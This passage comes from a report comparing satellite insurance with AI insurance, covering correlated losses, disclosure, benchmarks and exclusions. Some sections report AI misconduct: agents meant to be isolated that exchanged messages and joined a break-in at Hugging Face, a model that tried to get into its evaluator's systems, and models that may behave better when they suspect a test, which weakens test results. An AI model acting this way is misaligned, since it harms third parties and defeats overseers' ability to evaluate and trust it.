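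A storm severe enough to damage many insured satellites would probably cause claims on the ground as well. Lloyd's, in *Insurance industry impact*, gives the example of cyber insurance, where attackers could find unexpected ways into computer systems while their owners were recovering from the storm. The parent companies that normally support space insurers in a bad year would then be losing money elsewhere too.

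Debris works differently, because one loss can cause the next. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium satellite, and the collision left thousands of fragments that could hit other satellites. HDI Global Specialty (2023) estimates that well over one million objects at least 1 cm across are in Earth orbit, although it thinks films and articles have exaggerated the danger of collisions. So far, debris has been a smaller problem for insurers than design faults, partly because the most crowded orbits contain few insured satellites. Those orbits are about to get more crowded. In November 2026 Sellers reported that the US communications regulator had approved Starmind, a SpaceX network of up to a million satellites for orbiting data centres. If SpaceX builds even a small part of it, low orbit will hold many thousands of satellites that share a design and could collide with one another.

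### Disaster scenarios

Insurers can't estimate the correlation between satellite losses from a handful of such events, so they assume a disaster and add up what it would cost them. In *Preparing for the Worst*, Wade, Gubby and Hoffer (2014) describe the "realistic disaster scenarios" they developed for space at Atrium, a group of insurers at Lloyd's. Every Lloyd's syndicate that insured space risks had to report its potential losses under these scenarios four times a year. European rules were about to require each syndicate to calculate how much capital it needed, considering extreme events as well as past results.

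At the time, insurers covered about 30 launches a year and another 150 satellites in orbit, with a total insured value of more than $25 billion. If a storm cost every owner just 5% of the sum insured, insurers would owe $1.25 billion, the same as for the total loss of nine average satellites. A storm deserves its own scenario because a review of satellites one by one could easily miss such a loss, since no single claim would be remarkable.

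Wade and colleagues had recently revised the scenarios to allow for busier low orbits and for consolidation among suppliers. Consolidation matters because satellites from rival manufacturers can contain the same part. An insurer that only counted the 601 or 702 satellites it covers would miss a faulty component that several manufacturers buy from one company, and its underwriters may not know who made every relay.

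The scenarios, like the US Treasury's terrorism exercise, show how much a syndicate could owe but not how often. A syndicate that knows it could lose $60 million to one storm can still decide to cover fewer satellites. The assumptions come from experts, though, who would have had trouble imagining the fogged mirrors before 2001.

### Many businesses, a few models

Businesses that use AI mostly rely on a few developers' models. Insurers may treat a law firm, a hospital and a retailer as unrelated risks, but if all three use the same model, a fault in it could produce claims from all of them on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* calls this foundation model concentration. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products.

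The shared fault could be a new version that starts inventing facts in reply to a certain kind of question, or a security hole in the system that serves the model to customers. A regulator might also order the developer to withdraw the model. The paper contrasts these events with a hurricane, which has an obvious beginning outside the insured businesses and a wind speed that roughly indicates how bad the damage will be. A faulty model has no such beginning or measure of severity, so insurers may find it hard to agree that an event has happened or how large it is.

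The space example also applies to AI, with different numbers. Suppose an insurer sells policies with a $1 million limit to 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million, and if the claims are independent it will nearly always pay between $70 million and $130 million. Now suppose a tenth of each business's risk comes from the AI model it uses, and the businesses are evenly split among four models. Expected claims are still $100 million, but each year there is a 0.4% chance that one of the models fails and all 2,500 of its customers make full claims, which would cost the insurer $2.5 billion.

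A year with a shared loss like that comes once in 250 years. An insurer that accepts a 1 in 200 chance of insolvency could therefore ignore it, keep about $120 million ready for claims, and still meet its own rule. If every customer used the same model, the disaster would come once in 1,000 years and cost $10 billion. Spreading customers across more models makes the shared loss smaller and more frequent, and so easier to insure, as long as the models don't have the same faults. They may well share some, since developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

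The insurer would also have to find out which AI models its customers use. Many customers may not know, because they buy software from one company that buys access to a model from another company. Satellite underwriters, by contrast, receive the technical reports for each satellite.

### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* also maps what insurers say they cover. In May 2026 it compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and clauses. The threats came mostly from public catalogues of AI security problems, and ranged from invented facts to deepfake fraud. Of the 26, 14 offer AI cover, six are older kinds of policy that don't mention AI, and six are sets of exclusions. Three people independently gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes, then settled disagreements by discussion.

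| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The insurer says it covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | The policy rules it out | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little public evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

Where insurers have taken a visible position, slightly more than half of the entries are claims to provide cover. The researchers warn that this is an upper limit, because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and the contract may be narrower than the advertisement. Many of the threats also overlap, so the count of 55 partly reflects how finely security specialists divide them.

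The threats insurers cover most often arise separately at each customer. Eight of the products claim to cover invented facts, and nine claim to cover copyright infringement. However, coverage doesn't track how often things go wrong. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but a companion study that the paper cites found that drift caused none of the 3,054 AI incidents it examined from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent problem, and three products cover it.

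Only one of the 55 threats is the failure of a model that many businesses depend on. Three products might pay a single customer's claim after such a failure: the AI agent policy from AIUC, the autonomous-system policy from the Lloyd's insurer Apollo, and ordinary cyber insurance. The researchers coded all three as silent. They found no public product, such as reinsurance, that would protect insurers against claims from many customers at once. Such protection may still exist, since reinsurance contracts are private.

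Silent cover, where AI losses fall under policies that weren't written with AI in mind, makes the shared loss harder to measure. The same failed model could lead to claims under a company's cyber, professional liability and directors' policies. An insurer that sells all of these could judge the total exposure under its AI policies acceptable and still owe far more under the others. Some products limit the insurer's losses. Munich Re's performance guarantee, for example, seems to have a limit for each guarantee and regular reports from customers, which could reveal a cluster of failures early. These terms protect Munich Re, but customers' losses above the limit remain just as correlated.

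### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

An underwriter could reasonably treat the mistakes of 1,200 human contractors who had never met as separate, because such contractors would be unlikely to commit the same offence in the same week. The agents were much more alike. If each had independently had a 1% chance of misbehaving, about 12 would have done so, and 700 would have been practically impossible. Their chance of misbehaving must have depended on something they shared.

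The cause could have been the model, the task or the messages. METR's account describes agents that influenced one another, which resembles debris more than fogged mirrors, and the incident doesn't show how many agents would have joined in if the isolation had worked. Around 500 did not join, so even agents this similar don't all behave alike. The incident was also one test at one company. An insurer covering OpenAI would have had one claim, not 700, and the case doesn't directly show how many customers a single fault would affect.

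Correlation between test runs weakens the idea that they can replace a loss history. The rule of three treats 3,000 runs without a failure as 3,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between runs is as low as 0.01, the formula above makes them equivalent to about 97 independent runs, at least for estimating an average failure rate. The correlation might come from the agents themselves, or from a test that differs from real use in the same way every time.

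### Can a developer fix the fault in time?

An optimist can answer that AI faults are much easier to repair than satellite faults. Engineers could not repair the relays in a 601 or the mirrors on a 702 once the satellite was in orbit. AI losses are correlated because customers share a model, but for the same reason a developer can stop the losses for every customer within hours by withdrawing the model or restoring the previous version.

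For some losses, such as those from a model that slowly makes small errors, an early repair removes most of the cost. Insurers could reasonably charge less to cover a developer that can quickly go back to an older version. A satellite owner's closest options are sending new commands or launching a spare.

But a faulty update reaches customers as quickly as a repair does. Suppose an update causes a costly mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and customers run a billion tasks a day. If the developer withdraws it after six hours, it will already have caused 2,500 such mistakes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. It withdrew the update after about 80 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate some 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. Parametrix, which specialises in insuring cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the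 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion, and thought insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that.

The satellite failures accumulated over years, and insurers could change their terms between them. A faulty AI model would produce most of its claims in one policy year, before insurers could change their terms at renewal.

Withdrawing the model can itself be a disaster. All the developer's customers lose it at the same moment, and a hospital or bank that has built its work around it stops working. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests that customers keep a second supplier as a real backup, not a nominal one. They would have to pay for it even in years without a failure, much as satellite operators do for a spare satellite.

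Other faults take a long time to notice. If a model writes code with a subtle security flaw, the flawed code stays in customers' systems after the developer has repaired the model, and each customer has to find it. Developers also can't withdraw a model once the public has downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work), so anyone with a copy can keep running the faulty version.

For the catastrophes that Trout and colleagues describe, a repair helps only if somebody notices the danger before the harm is done. A developer that learns its model has helped someone make a biological weapon can block the next request but can't take back the answer. In the loss-of-control scenario, the developer would by definition no longer be able to switch the system off.

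## What operators know and insurers do not

An insurer can lack information about a risk because only the operator has it, which economists call information asymmetry, or because nobody does. These two cases affect the market differently and have different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because the insurer is equally uninformed in both.

Suppose half the satellites of one design contain a faulty part. A faulty satellite has a 20% chance of failing in its first year, and a sound one has a 2% chance. If nobody can tell them apart, each satellite has an 11% chance of failing, and an insurer can charge everyone 11% of the insured value plus its costs. Now suppose only the owners know which satellites are faulty. At 11%, the owner of a sound satellite would pay more than five times the expected claim, so that owner may not buy cover. If only the owners of faulty satellites still buy, an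 insurer that keeps charging 11% will pay out almost twice what it collects.

This is adverse selection, the tendency of higher-risk customers to buy insurance and lower-risk customers to go without. An insurer can counter it by asking customers what they know about their risks. If nobody knows, insurers can learn about the risks only from tests or failures.

### What owners have to tell

Satellite insurers learn a lot before they agree to provide cover. According to the FAA, they use the broker's technical reports to analyse the version of the rocket, the orbit and even the launch site. They can ask about test results, and they know the rocket's flight history because launches are hard to hide. When an owner renews cover in orbit, the health certificate updates insurers on the satellite's condition.

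English law, which governs much of what London insurers sell, also requires owners to disclose what they know about the risk. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose every material fact that it knows or ought to know, including whatever a reasonable search would have turned up, or at least enough to prompt the insurer to ask. If an owner innocently leaves out a fault and pays 10% for $300 million of cover, when insurers would have charged 15% had they known, they can cut a total-loss claim to 10/15 of its value, or $200 million. If the owner hid the fault deliberately, they can refuse the claim and keep the premium.

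A duty like this applies when the operator knows something the insurer does not. SES, for instance, left two O3b mPOWER satellites out of its claim because it had known about their fault before launch. But no search would have uncovered a defect that nobody had noticed.

### Satellites on the weapons list

Governments sometimes stop satellite owners from giving insurers information that both sides want shared. In 1999 the United States put commercial communications satellites on the list of weapons covered by its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of weapons and of information about them. Owners then needed a State Department licence to show a foreigner, including a foreign insurer, almost any technical detail that wasn't already public. Insurers had helped bring this about by demanding investigations into Chinese rocket failures, which led to allegations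 that two American satellite makers had given China sensitive technical information during the investigations.

Most space insurance capacity came from outside the United States. The FAA reported in 2002 that when the licence didn't arrive, foreign insurers had to turn the risk down or price it with little information. Either response could raise the price. In the auction simulated earlier, cutting the number of bidders from ten to five raised the average price by about 13%.

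The rules also slowed claims, because underwriters want to know what went wrong before they pay. SpaceNews reported in 2005 that an American company needed permission to return satellite data to the foreign insurer that had sent it. Several insurers had broken the rules, apparently without realising they held controlled data. The United States moved most commercial communications satellites to a less restrictive list in 2014.

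A similar episode occurred in AI in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer to comply, according to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026). Access has since returned. A Zurich or London insurer that priced its policies by testing those models would have lost its main source of information without warning.

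### EchoStar 4 and MEASAT-3

Once a satellite fails in orbit, nobody can open it up to find out why, so the operator and the insurer have to argue from the data it sent back.

EchoStar 4 launched in May 1998, and its solar arrays failed to open fully. Its propulsion and temperature-control systems then developed faults, some of them after the insurance had expired. The policy counted the loss of half the satellite's capacity as a total loss, so the dispute was over whether the stuck arrays had caused the later faults. EchoStar said they had and claimed $219.3 million. The underwriters said the faults were unrelated and offered $88 million, according to SpaceNews.

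EchoStar filed its claim in September 1998, and the dispute reached an arbitration panel in New York in April 2003. In March 2005 the insurers agreed to pay $240 million, as Via Satellite's *EchoStar Settles Insurance Claim* (2005) reported from the company's filing with the US financial regulator. That was the whole claim plus about 9%, which is poor interest for a wait of six and a half years. EchoStar had sought more than $400 million, including a penalty for bad faith, though it also kept the satellite, which was still working. (The stuck panels had popped open by themselves in September 2004, too late to restore much capacity.)

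EchoStar's relations with its insurers had broken down long before the settlement. It accused them of colluding to overcharge it, an allegation it later dropped, and stopped insuring much of its fleet. By 2003 it had instead set aside $151 million, which a single catastrophic failure could use up, according to Via Satellite's *EchoStar Gambles On Insurance* (2003). Insurers also changed their terms, and most later policies required a 75% loss of capacity before an owner could claim a total loss.

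The Malaysian satellite MEASAT-3 stopped working normally in June 2021, six months before the end of its 15-year design life. It had run out of usable fuel sooner than its operator, Measat, expected. One underwriter told SpaceNews that Measat "thought they'd get another two years out of it". The insurance claim was reportedly around $45 million.

Measat would presumably have reported the remaining fuel to insurers before it renewed its cover. But fuel floats in weightlessness, so an ordinary gauge doesn't work, and engineers often estimate what is left by subtracting what they think each engine firing used. Small errors add up over 15 years. Measat may therefore have given insurers its honest best estimate, in which case both sides were wrong. Even then, if the missing fuel was already gone when the policy began, insurers could argue that nothing had failed during the policy. The two sides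 were still arguing in September 2022, when Seradata reported speculation that the case would go to arbitration. It is unclear how the dispute ended.

### When did Boeing know?

Ground tests missed the problem that fogged the mirrors on Boeing's first six 702 satellites, so neither Boeing nor the insurers seem to have known about it at first. But Boeing's customers launched the satellites over 17 months, from December 1999 to May 2001, and Boeing could have learned about the fogging on the early ones before the last ones launched.

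The insurers paid the satellites' owners $875 million on claims of $1.6 billion, then tried to recover some of the money by accusing Boeing of gross negligence. They said Boeing had not told them about the defect while there was still time to correct it on the remaining satellites. Boeing called the charge "without merit", according to FlightGlobal.

The first case to be decided concerned Thuraya's satellite, the second of the six, which launched in October 2000. Its insurers had paid $252 million and wanted $219 million back, plus interest. In January 2009 the arbitrators rejected the claim and awarded Boeing its expenses, SpaceNews reported. The ruling supports shared ignorance about the early satellites, although Boeing could have known something without being grossly negligent. The insurers expected their strongest case to be over XM's satellites, which launched last, but it never went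 to arbitration. One large underwriter refused to pay its share of XM's claim. Another insurer suggested that the refusal might have had more to do with what XM had told its underwriters than with Boeing's conduct.

So both sides may have been ignorant in 1999 and only the insurers by 2001. The duty of disclosure also helped little, because it binds the owner who buys the policy, and the manufacturer usually knows the hardware better. AI insurers face the same difficulty. A hospital that insures its use of an AI tool can describe how its staff use it, but only the developer knows how it trained the underlying model and which problems it found in testing.

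Some ignorance remained even after Boeing had explained the fogging, since neither owners nor insurers could predict how long the satellites would last.

### Do worse satellites buy more insurance?

Many satellite owners, including SpaceX, go without insurance, but the explanations given don't point to adverse selection, in which owners of reliable satellites would be more likely to go without. According to Seradata, large constellations go uninsured because they have enough spare satellites to cope with failures, which is true whether or not each satellite is reliable. EchoStar stopped buying insurance after a dispute about a claim.

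The Ariane figures from 2008 suggest the opposite. Ariane's customers paid about three times their expected claims and other customers about twice theirs, so Ariane's customers had the most reason to stop buying insurance, but they kept buying it. Part of the reason is probably that lenders often require insurance. When EchoStar cut back its cover, the terms of its bonds required it to hold extra cash. Such requirements keep good risks in the market even when the price is unfair to them.

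A proper test would compare the failure rates of insured and uninsured satellites of similar design. If the true rates were 10% and 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 satellites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At roughly 30 insured launches a year, as in 2014, it would take about 45 years to reach that number. The space record therefore can't rule out mild adverse selection, but it shows little sign of the severe kind that makes a market collapse.

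A similar problem is easier to see among the insurers. According to Seradata, brokers run blind auctions in which each insurer quotes a rate without knowing the other bids, and experienced insurers do most of the technical analysis and then lose the business to less able ones. In the example with the faulty part, an expert who could tell the satellites apart would quote a little over 2% for the sound ones and over 20% for the faulty ones. A newcomer quoting 12% for everything would win only the faulty satellites. The newcomer would eventually lose money, but until then the expert would be paying engineers while selling less cover. David Todd of Seradata warned in 2022 that the market would eventually fail unless expert underwriters had some reason to stay.

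### Restricted models and saturated benchmarks

In June 2026 Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Gallagher, published a report on why insurers struggle to price AI. Pocock, who heads the firm's cyber security work and wrote the report, starts from Anthropic's decision to release Mythos only to vetted partners. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

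The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was able to evaluate Mythos on offensive hacking tasks. It also found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, did about as well on them. But insurers couldn't run their own tests, and a published result on one kind of task gives them much less information than a satellite underwriter's file.

Pocock's other complaint applies to every model. Developers and customers mostly compare models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists the gaps he found:

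- Benchmarks measure performance, and a model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that lead to a lawsuit.
- Developers increasingly train models on the benchmark material itself, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Tuning for the same narrow tests makes models more alike, so they are more likely to fail alike.
- No standard test measures whether a fault would hit many customers at once.
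- Users can type an unlimited variety of things, and fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

Scores also bunch together near the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a test of programming. If almost every good model gets a similar score, an underwriter can't use it to decide which customer to charge more.

Restricted access is an information asymmetry, since Anthropic could show its tests to an insurer. The weakness of benchmarks is mostly a problem for developers and insurers alike. A developer has more test results and user complaints than anybody else, but it can't predict the number of lawsuits from a benchmark score either. Pocock thinks better evaluation would let insurers reward safer systems, and that without it they will treat a developer's size and brand as evidence of safety. His firm would earn commissions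 in a larger AI insurance market, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

Testing a model is cheap. Risk & Insurance reports that one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. At that price, the insurer from the previous section, whose 10,000 customers used four models, could test all four for about $2 per policy. Finding out what each customer does with its model is much harder. The Royal Gazette reports that Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re asked whether underwriters should study past lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Underwriters can't afford to stress-test a small firm's systems by hand, whereas a $30 million satellite premium pays for a lot of engineering.

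Underwriters collect little data even on how their customers use AI, according to a Lloyd's Market Association finding reported by CSIS. CSIS expects this to lead to adverse selection, with the riskiest users the most eager to buy cover. But the problem may not be severe. More than 90% of the corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey wanted cover for AI risks, so demand doesn't come only from the riskiest users, though fewer might buy cover when they have to pay for it.

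### When a model suspects a test

An AI model might behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a solar panel.

An insurer could then rely only on the runs in which the model did not suspect a test. The 3,000 clean runs from the second section put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model suspected a test in 90% of them, only 300 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to 1 in 100. At a million requests a day, customers could see up to 10,000 failures instead of up to 1,000.

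That calculation is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. It may also consider this during real work, which would make the tests more realistic. Tests for ordinary cover, such as checking whether a chatbot quotes the right refund, also look much more like the real job. Test results are most doubtful for the rare, deliberate misbehaviour that a catastrophe policy would have to price. The developer may know little more than an insurer about how its model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, so this too is mostly something neither side knows.

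Cheating also distorts scores. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model given a hacking test that a set-up error had made impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems and triggered a security alert, but caused no harm. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums. An underwriter who took such scores at face value could overestimate a model's skill and undercharge to cover its mistakes.

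### Audits, certificates and incident reports

The main proposals for giving AI insurers more information each correspond roughly to something satellite insurers already have.

| Satellite insurers see | AI equivalent | What insurers would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports and briefings | Independent audit | Whatever the company itself doesn't know |
| Results of ground tests | Certificate, such as AIUC-1 | Differences between systems that both pass |
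| Flight history | Incident database | How often the system worked properly |
| Health certificate at renewal | Repeat audits or monitoring | Changes since the last check |
| Data sent back after a failure | Logs, and reruns of the same model | Records the developer has deleted or withholds |

Independent audits address the information asymmetry most directly. CSIS wants governments to license organisations that would verify how companies use AI, including whether the safeguards they describe exist. An auditor could establish which models a company runs and who checks their output. Audits are better than satellite briefings in one respect, because an auditor can test the system customers are using, while no underwriter can test a satellite after launch. An audit can't uncover what the company itself doesn't know unless the auditor runs new tests.

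Certificates are cheaper to use because one assessment can serve every insurer. AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, combines a review of the customer's safeguards with technical tests. Because the company also insures agents, it would lose money if it issued certificates too freely. Trout and colleagues cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers backed in the 1890s to test electrical equipment.

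A certificate, however, is much less detailed than a satellite's technical file. If a barely adequate agent and an excellent one both pass and the insurer charges the same price for each, the excellent agent's operator has a reason to leave, as the owners of sound satellites did. The insurer therefore needs the test scores as well as the pass result. The scores also need to be recent, since a certificate issued in March may describe a product that the developer replaced in June.

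Incident databases would reduce shared ignorance by collecting failures that no single company has seen often enough to understand. CSIS proposes one at NIST, the US standards agency. It would be modelled on the aviation system in which pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the FAA, which can punish them. CSIS considers the database its cheapest proposal and the one on which the others depend.

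Insurers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of failures alone. The 7% figure for launches also required a count of successful launches. CSIS cites 362 AI incidents recorded in 2025, up 55% from 2024. If AI use grew by more than 55%, the number of recorded incidents per use fell, but the incident database doesn't show how much use grew. Insurers could ask customers for a measure of use, such as how many tasks their agents completed.

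Insurers also hold useful information. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists have, since the 1980s, studied insurers' files on settled malpractice cases to learn what went wrong. Space insurers have been less open. The EchoStar settlement included nondisclosure clauses, so outsiders learned the amount but little about how the arguments over the satellite were resolved.

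AI claims should be easier to investigate than satellite claims if developers keep their logs and old models. An investigator could run the same version of a model on the same input many times to see how often it repeats a mistake, or remove one suspected cause to see whether the mistake disappears. Investigators could not run these tests on EchoStar 4. But the developer holds the evidence and may be the party the insurer wants to sue, much as Boeing was.

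An incident database would ideally contain no catastrophes, and a certificate based on ordinary tasks would provide little information about catastrophic risk. Audits would be the most useful, because a frontier developer's internal tests may show warning signs that it hasn't published. An insurer with full access could refuse to cover a developer that ignored those signs. If the tests showed nothing alarming, the insurer would be like the underwriters of the first Boeing 702, who saw test reports that gave no hint of the fogging.

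## Where cover disappeared, in orbit and in AI

Owners insure only about 300 of the more than 10,000 satellites in orbit. Insurers do turn down risks they can't judge, but that isn't why most of the others are uninsured. Many go without cover because their owners would rather replace a broken satellite than pay a premium.

A policy sells when the lowest premium the insurer will accept is no higher than the most the customer will pay. The insurer's minimum comes from the premium formula in the second section. The customer's maximum is its own estimate of the expected loss, plus whatever extra it will pay to avoid a very bad year or to satisfy a lender. If the minimum is above the maximum, nobody buys, even though both sides could name a price. A risk is unpriceable only when no insurer will name a premium.

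Outsiders rarely see the quotes, so they have to infer which of these happened from the way the cover went missing.

| How the cover went missing | In orbit | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers exclude the cause | Terrorism and generic defects after 2001 | Standard exclusion forms from January 2026 |
| Insurers leave the class | Assure Space and low orbit, 2020 | No clear case yet |
| The price drives buyers away | Launch rates above 30% in 1986 | Little public evidence |
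| Buyers prefer to bear the loss | SpaceX and other constellations | Some large technology companies |
| Nobody ever offered it | A standard policy for lost income | Catastrophe cover in the billions |

### Terrorism, hidden defects and generative AI

Two exclusions became common in space policies after 2001, for different reasons. When they excluded terrorism, space insurers were probably reacting to the attacks of 11 September, which had drained the capital they share with aviation insurers. No terrorist had ever destroyed a satellite, so they also had no claims from which to estimate a premium. Terrorism against satellites was close to a risk that nobody could price, though there is little sign that satellite owners pressed for the cover.

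Insurers had already lost a lot of money to generic defects, so they had some idea how large the losses could be. The earlier example of 100 satellites, 20 of which share a hidden flaw, gives a rough price for covering it. Insurers would need to hold about $3.4 billion more to cover the flaw. If that money costs 10% a year, each of the 20 owners would pay $17 million a year for it, plus $2 million for the expected claim. The total is 9.5% of the sum insured every year, compared with the around 2% that owners paid in the 1990s for ordinary cover in orbit.

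An insurer could quote that price, but hardly any owner would accept it. The example's 1% chance of a defect is invented, and underwriters in 2002 had no reliable figure. But the cost of capital makes up nine-tenths of the premium, so a better estimate would have barely changed the price unless it was low enough for insurers to ignore the defect. Spreading the risk among large reinsurers would have helped more.

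Insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, publishes standard wording that many American insurers use. On 1 January 2026, its generative AI exclusion took effect for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people or damages their property. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. The companies filing exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

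The 80% figure measures what regulators allow, which may be more than insurers will use. AIG obtained approval for its exclusion to keep the option open and has no current plans to apply it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) still described insurers as "gearing up" to exclude AI. By November, Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, was saying that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had never bought an AI policy. Hinton adds that many have lost AI cover anyway.

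The amount of cover that has disappeared is hard to measure. CSIS reproduces a grid, adapted by the Geneva Association from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. Many of those 90 never had any cover to lose, although CSIS presents the grid as a picture of insurers retreating. For example, an employment policy can pay when an AI hiring tool discriminates, but nobody expects it to pay for a patent dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found exclusions in only about 6% of its combinations. It counted products unrelated to a risk separately from exclusions, which probably explains much of the difference.

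The grid showed cover as available for only a few risks, including injuries and physical damage from faulty AI, under product liability and general liability policies. ISO wrote its January exclusion for general liability policies, so the exclusions could remove existing cover for harm to strangers.

Many insurers also cover AI losses, but only up to a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum for one cause of loss. A company with a $10 million cyber policy might have only $250,000 of cover for AI losses. Sub-limits are better evidence about price than exclusions, because an insurer that sells a small amount of cover has evidently found terms it accepts.

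On 10 July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions, this time for AI agents. Eleven days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Older policies might not pay for an incident like that even without the new exclusions. CSIS notes that a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or a contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

Most insurers that excluded AI hadn't tried to price it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Specialist firms do price some of the excluded errors, such as invented refund policies and faulty code, so a standard exclusion for these mainly means that the insurer doesn't think the premium would justify the work of pricing them. Even the $5,000 needed to test one model could be more than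 a small firm pays for its whole policy.

Cyber insurance followed the same path. Insurers took digital losses out of general policies during the 2000s and 2010s while specialists built a separate product, a process CSIS estimates took about 20 years. In early 2022, most space policies still didn't cover cyberattacks (Goldman, 2022, *$35B in low Earth orbit satellites at risk*).

### Assure Space leaves low orbit

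In 2020 Assure Space, AmTrust's space insurance unit, stopped insuring spacecraft in low Earth orbit. The few policies it sold there over the following year excluded collision damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Pull Back as Risks of Satellite and Space Debris Collisions Surge* (2021). Its co-founder Richard Parker called collisions a significant risk that "we can't even get our arms around", which implies that the company didn't know what to charge.

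Other insurers thought they did know, or at least weren't worried enough to stop selling collision cover. Parker said at a webinar in June 2020 that customers were "not receptive" to his decision and "can go to any other insurer" (de Selding, *From a lonely outpost, underwriter Assure Space warns of satellite collision risk*). Satellite owners could still buy collision cover, though from one fewer insurer.

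Insurers can disagree this much because they have so few claims to learn from. Goldman counted 47 insured satellites in low orbit in early 2022, with a total insured value of $2.8 billion. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being destroyed in a collision, insurers should expect one claim in about 200 years and need $280,000 a year from all 47 owners to cover it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they should expect a claim about every 21 years and need $2.8 million a year. An underwriter could spend a whole career in this market without learning which figure was right, while an insurer that assumed the higher risk would charge ten times as much and sell nothing.

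Collisions also get more likely as low orbit fills up, so Parker may have been right to leave even if the risk in 2020 was small. His competitors eventually moved some way towards his position. De Selding's *Space insurers creating policies that assess collision risk* describes insurers who had begun to set premiums according to the danger in each orbit. If some insurers say a risk can't be priced and others later price it, the first group's doubts were about how far to trust an estimate.

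Goldman compared the $2.8 billion of insured satellites with at least $35 billion of assets that collisions in low orbit could threaten, excluding the International Space Station. Owners had therefore insured about 8% of those assets by value. Swiss Re counted more than $5 billion of cover in orbit in 2018, so either cover fell by almost half after that or the two counts included different satellites.

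No AI insurer has made a comparable exit, partly because the market is so new that insurers have little business to give up. But the broadest exclusion, which the insurer W. R. Berkley proposed in late 2025, comes close. It would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that incorporate it. CSIS points out that an insurer could invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff only alleged that AI played a part. A company that uses AI for customer service, hiring and accounts would still have a policy, but would struggle to predict when it would pay.

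### When the customer says no

In 1986, when launch insurance rates rose above 30%, some satellite operators stopped buying cover. Insurers could still set a price, but it may not have been a sensible one, because they were recovering past losses as well as paying for future ones.

A fair price can drive buyers away too. Leader's Edge (2020), an insurance magazine, reported a worry from one person in the industry that operators thought their satellites were unlikely to fail, and might not insure them if insurers priced the risk more realistically. Suppose the owner of a $200 million satellite puts the yearly chance of losing it at 1%, and the insurer puts it at 3%. The insurer needs at least $6 million a year to cover its expected claims. The owner thinks the cover is worth about $2 million, or perhaps $3 million including peace of mind. No policy will be sold, whichever estimate is closer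 to the truth.

AI developers seem likely to disagree with insurers in the same way, since a company that releases a model presumably believes the model is safe enough. Public examples are scarce because neither side publishes the quotes it gives or refuses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives against lawsuits, are rising, though the company seems to be paying the higher price.

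In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that explicitly includes generative AI. If a firm pays $50,000 a year for a policy with a $5 million limit, an extra 10% is $5,000. That covers expected claims only if the yearly chance of a full AI claim is no more than 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 1,000 it leaves nothing for expenses. This could be why some cover for ordinary businesses is missing, even when customers and insurers both say they want it.

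### Ten thousand satellites and few policies

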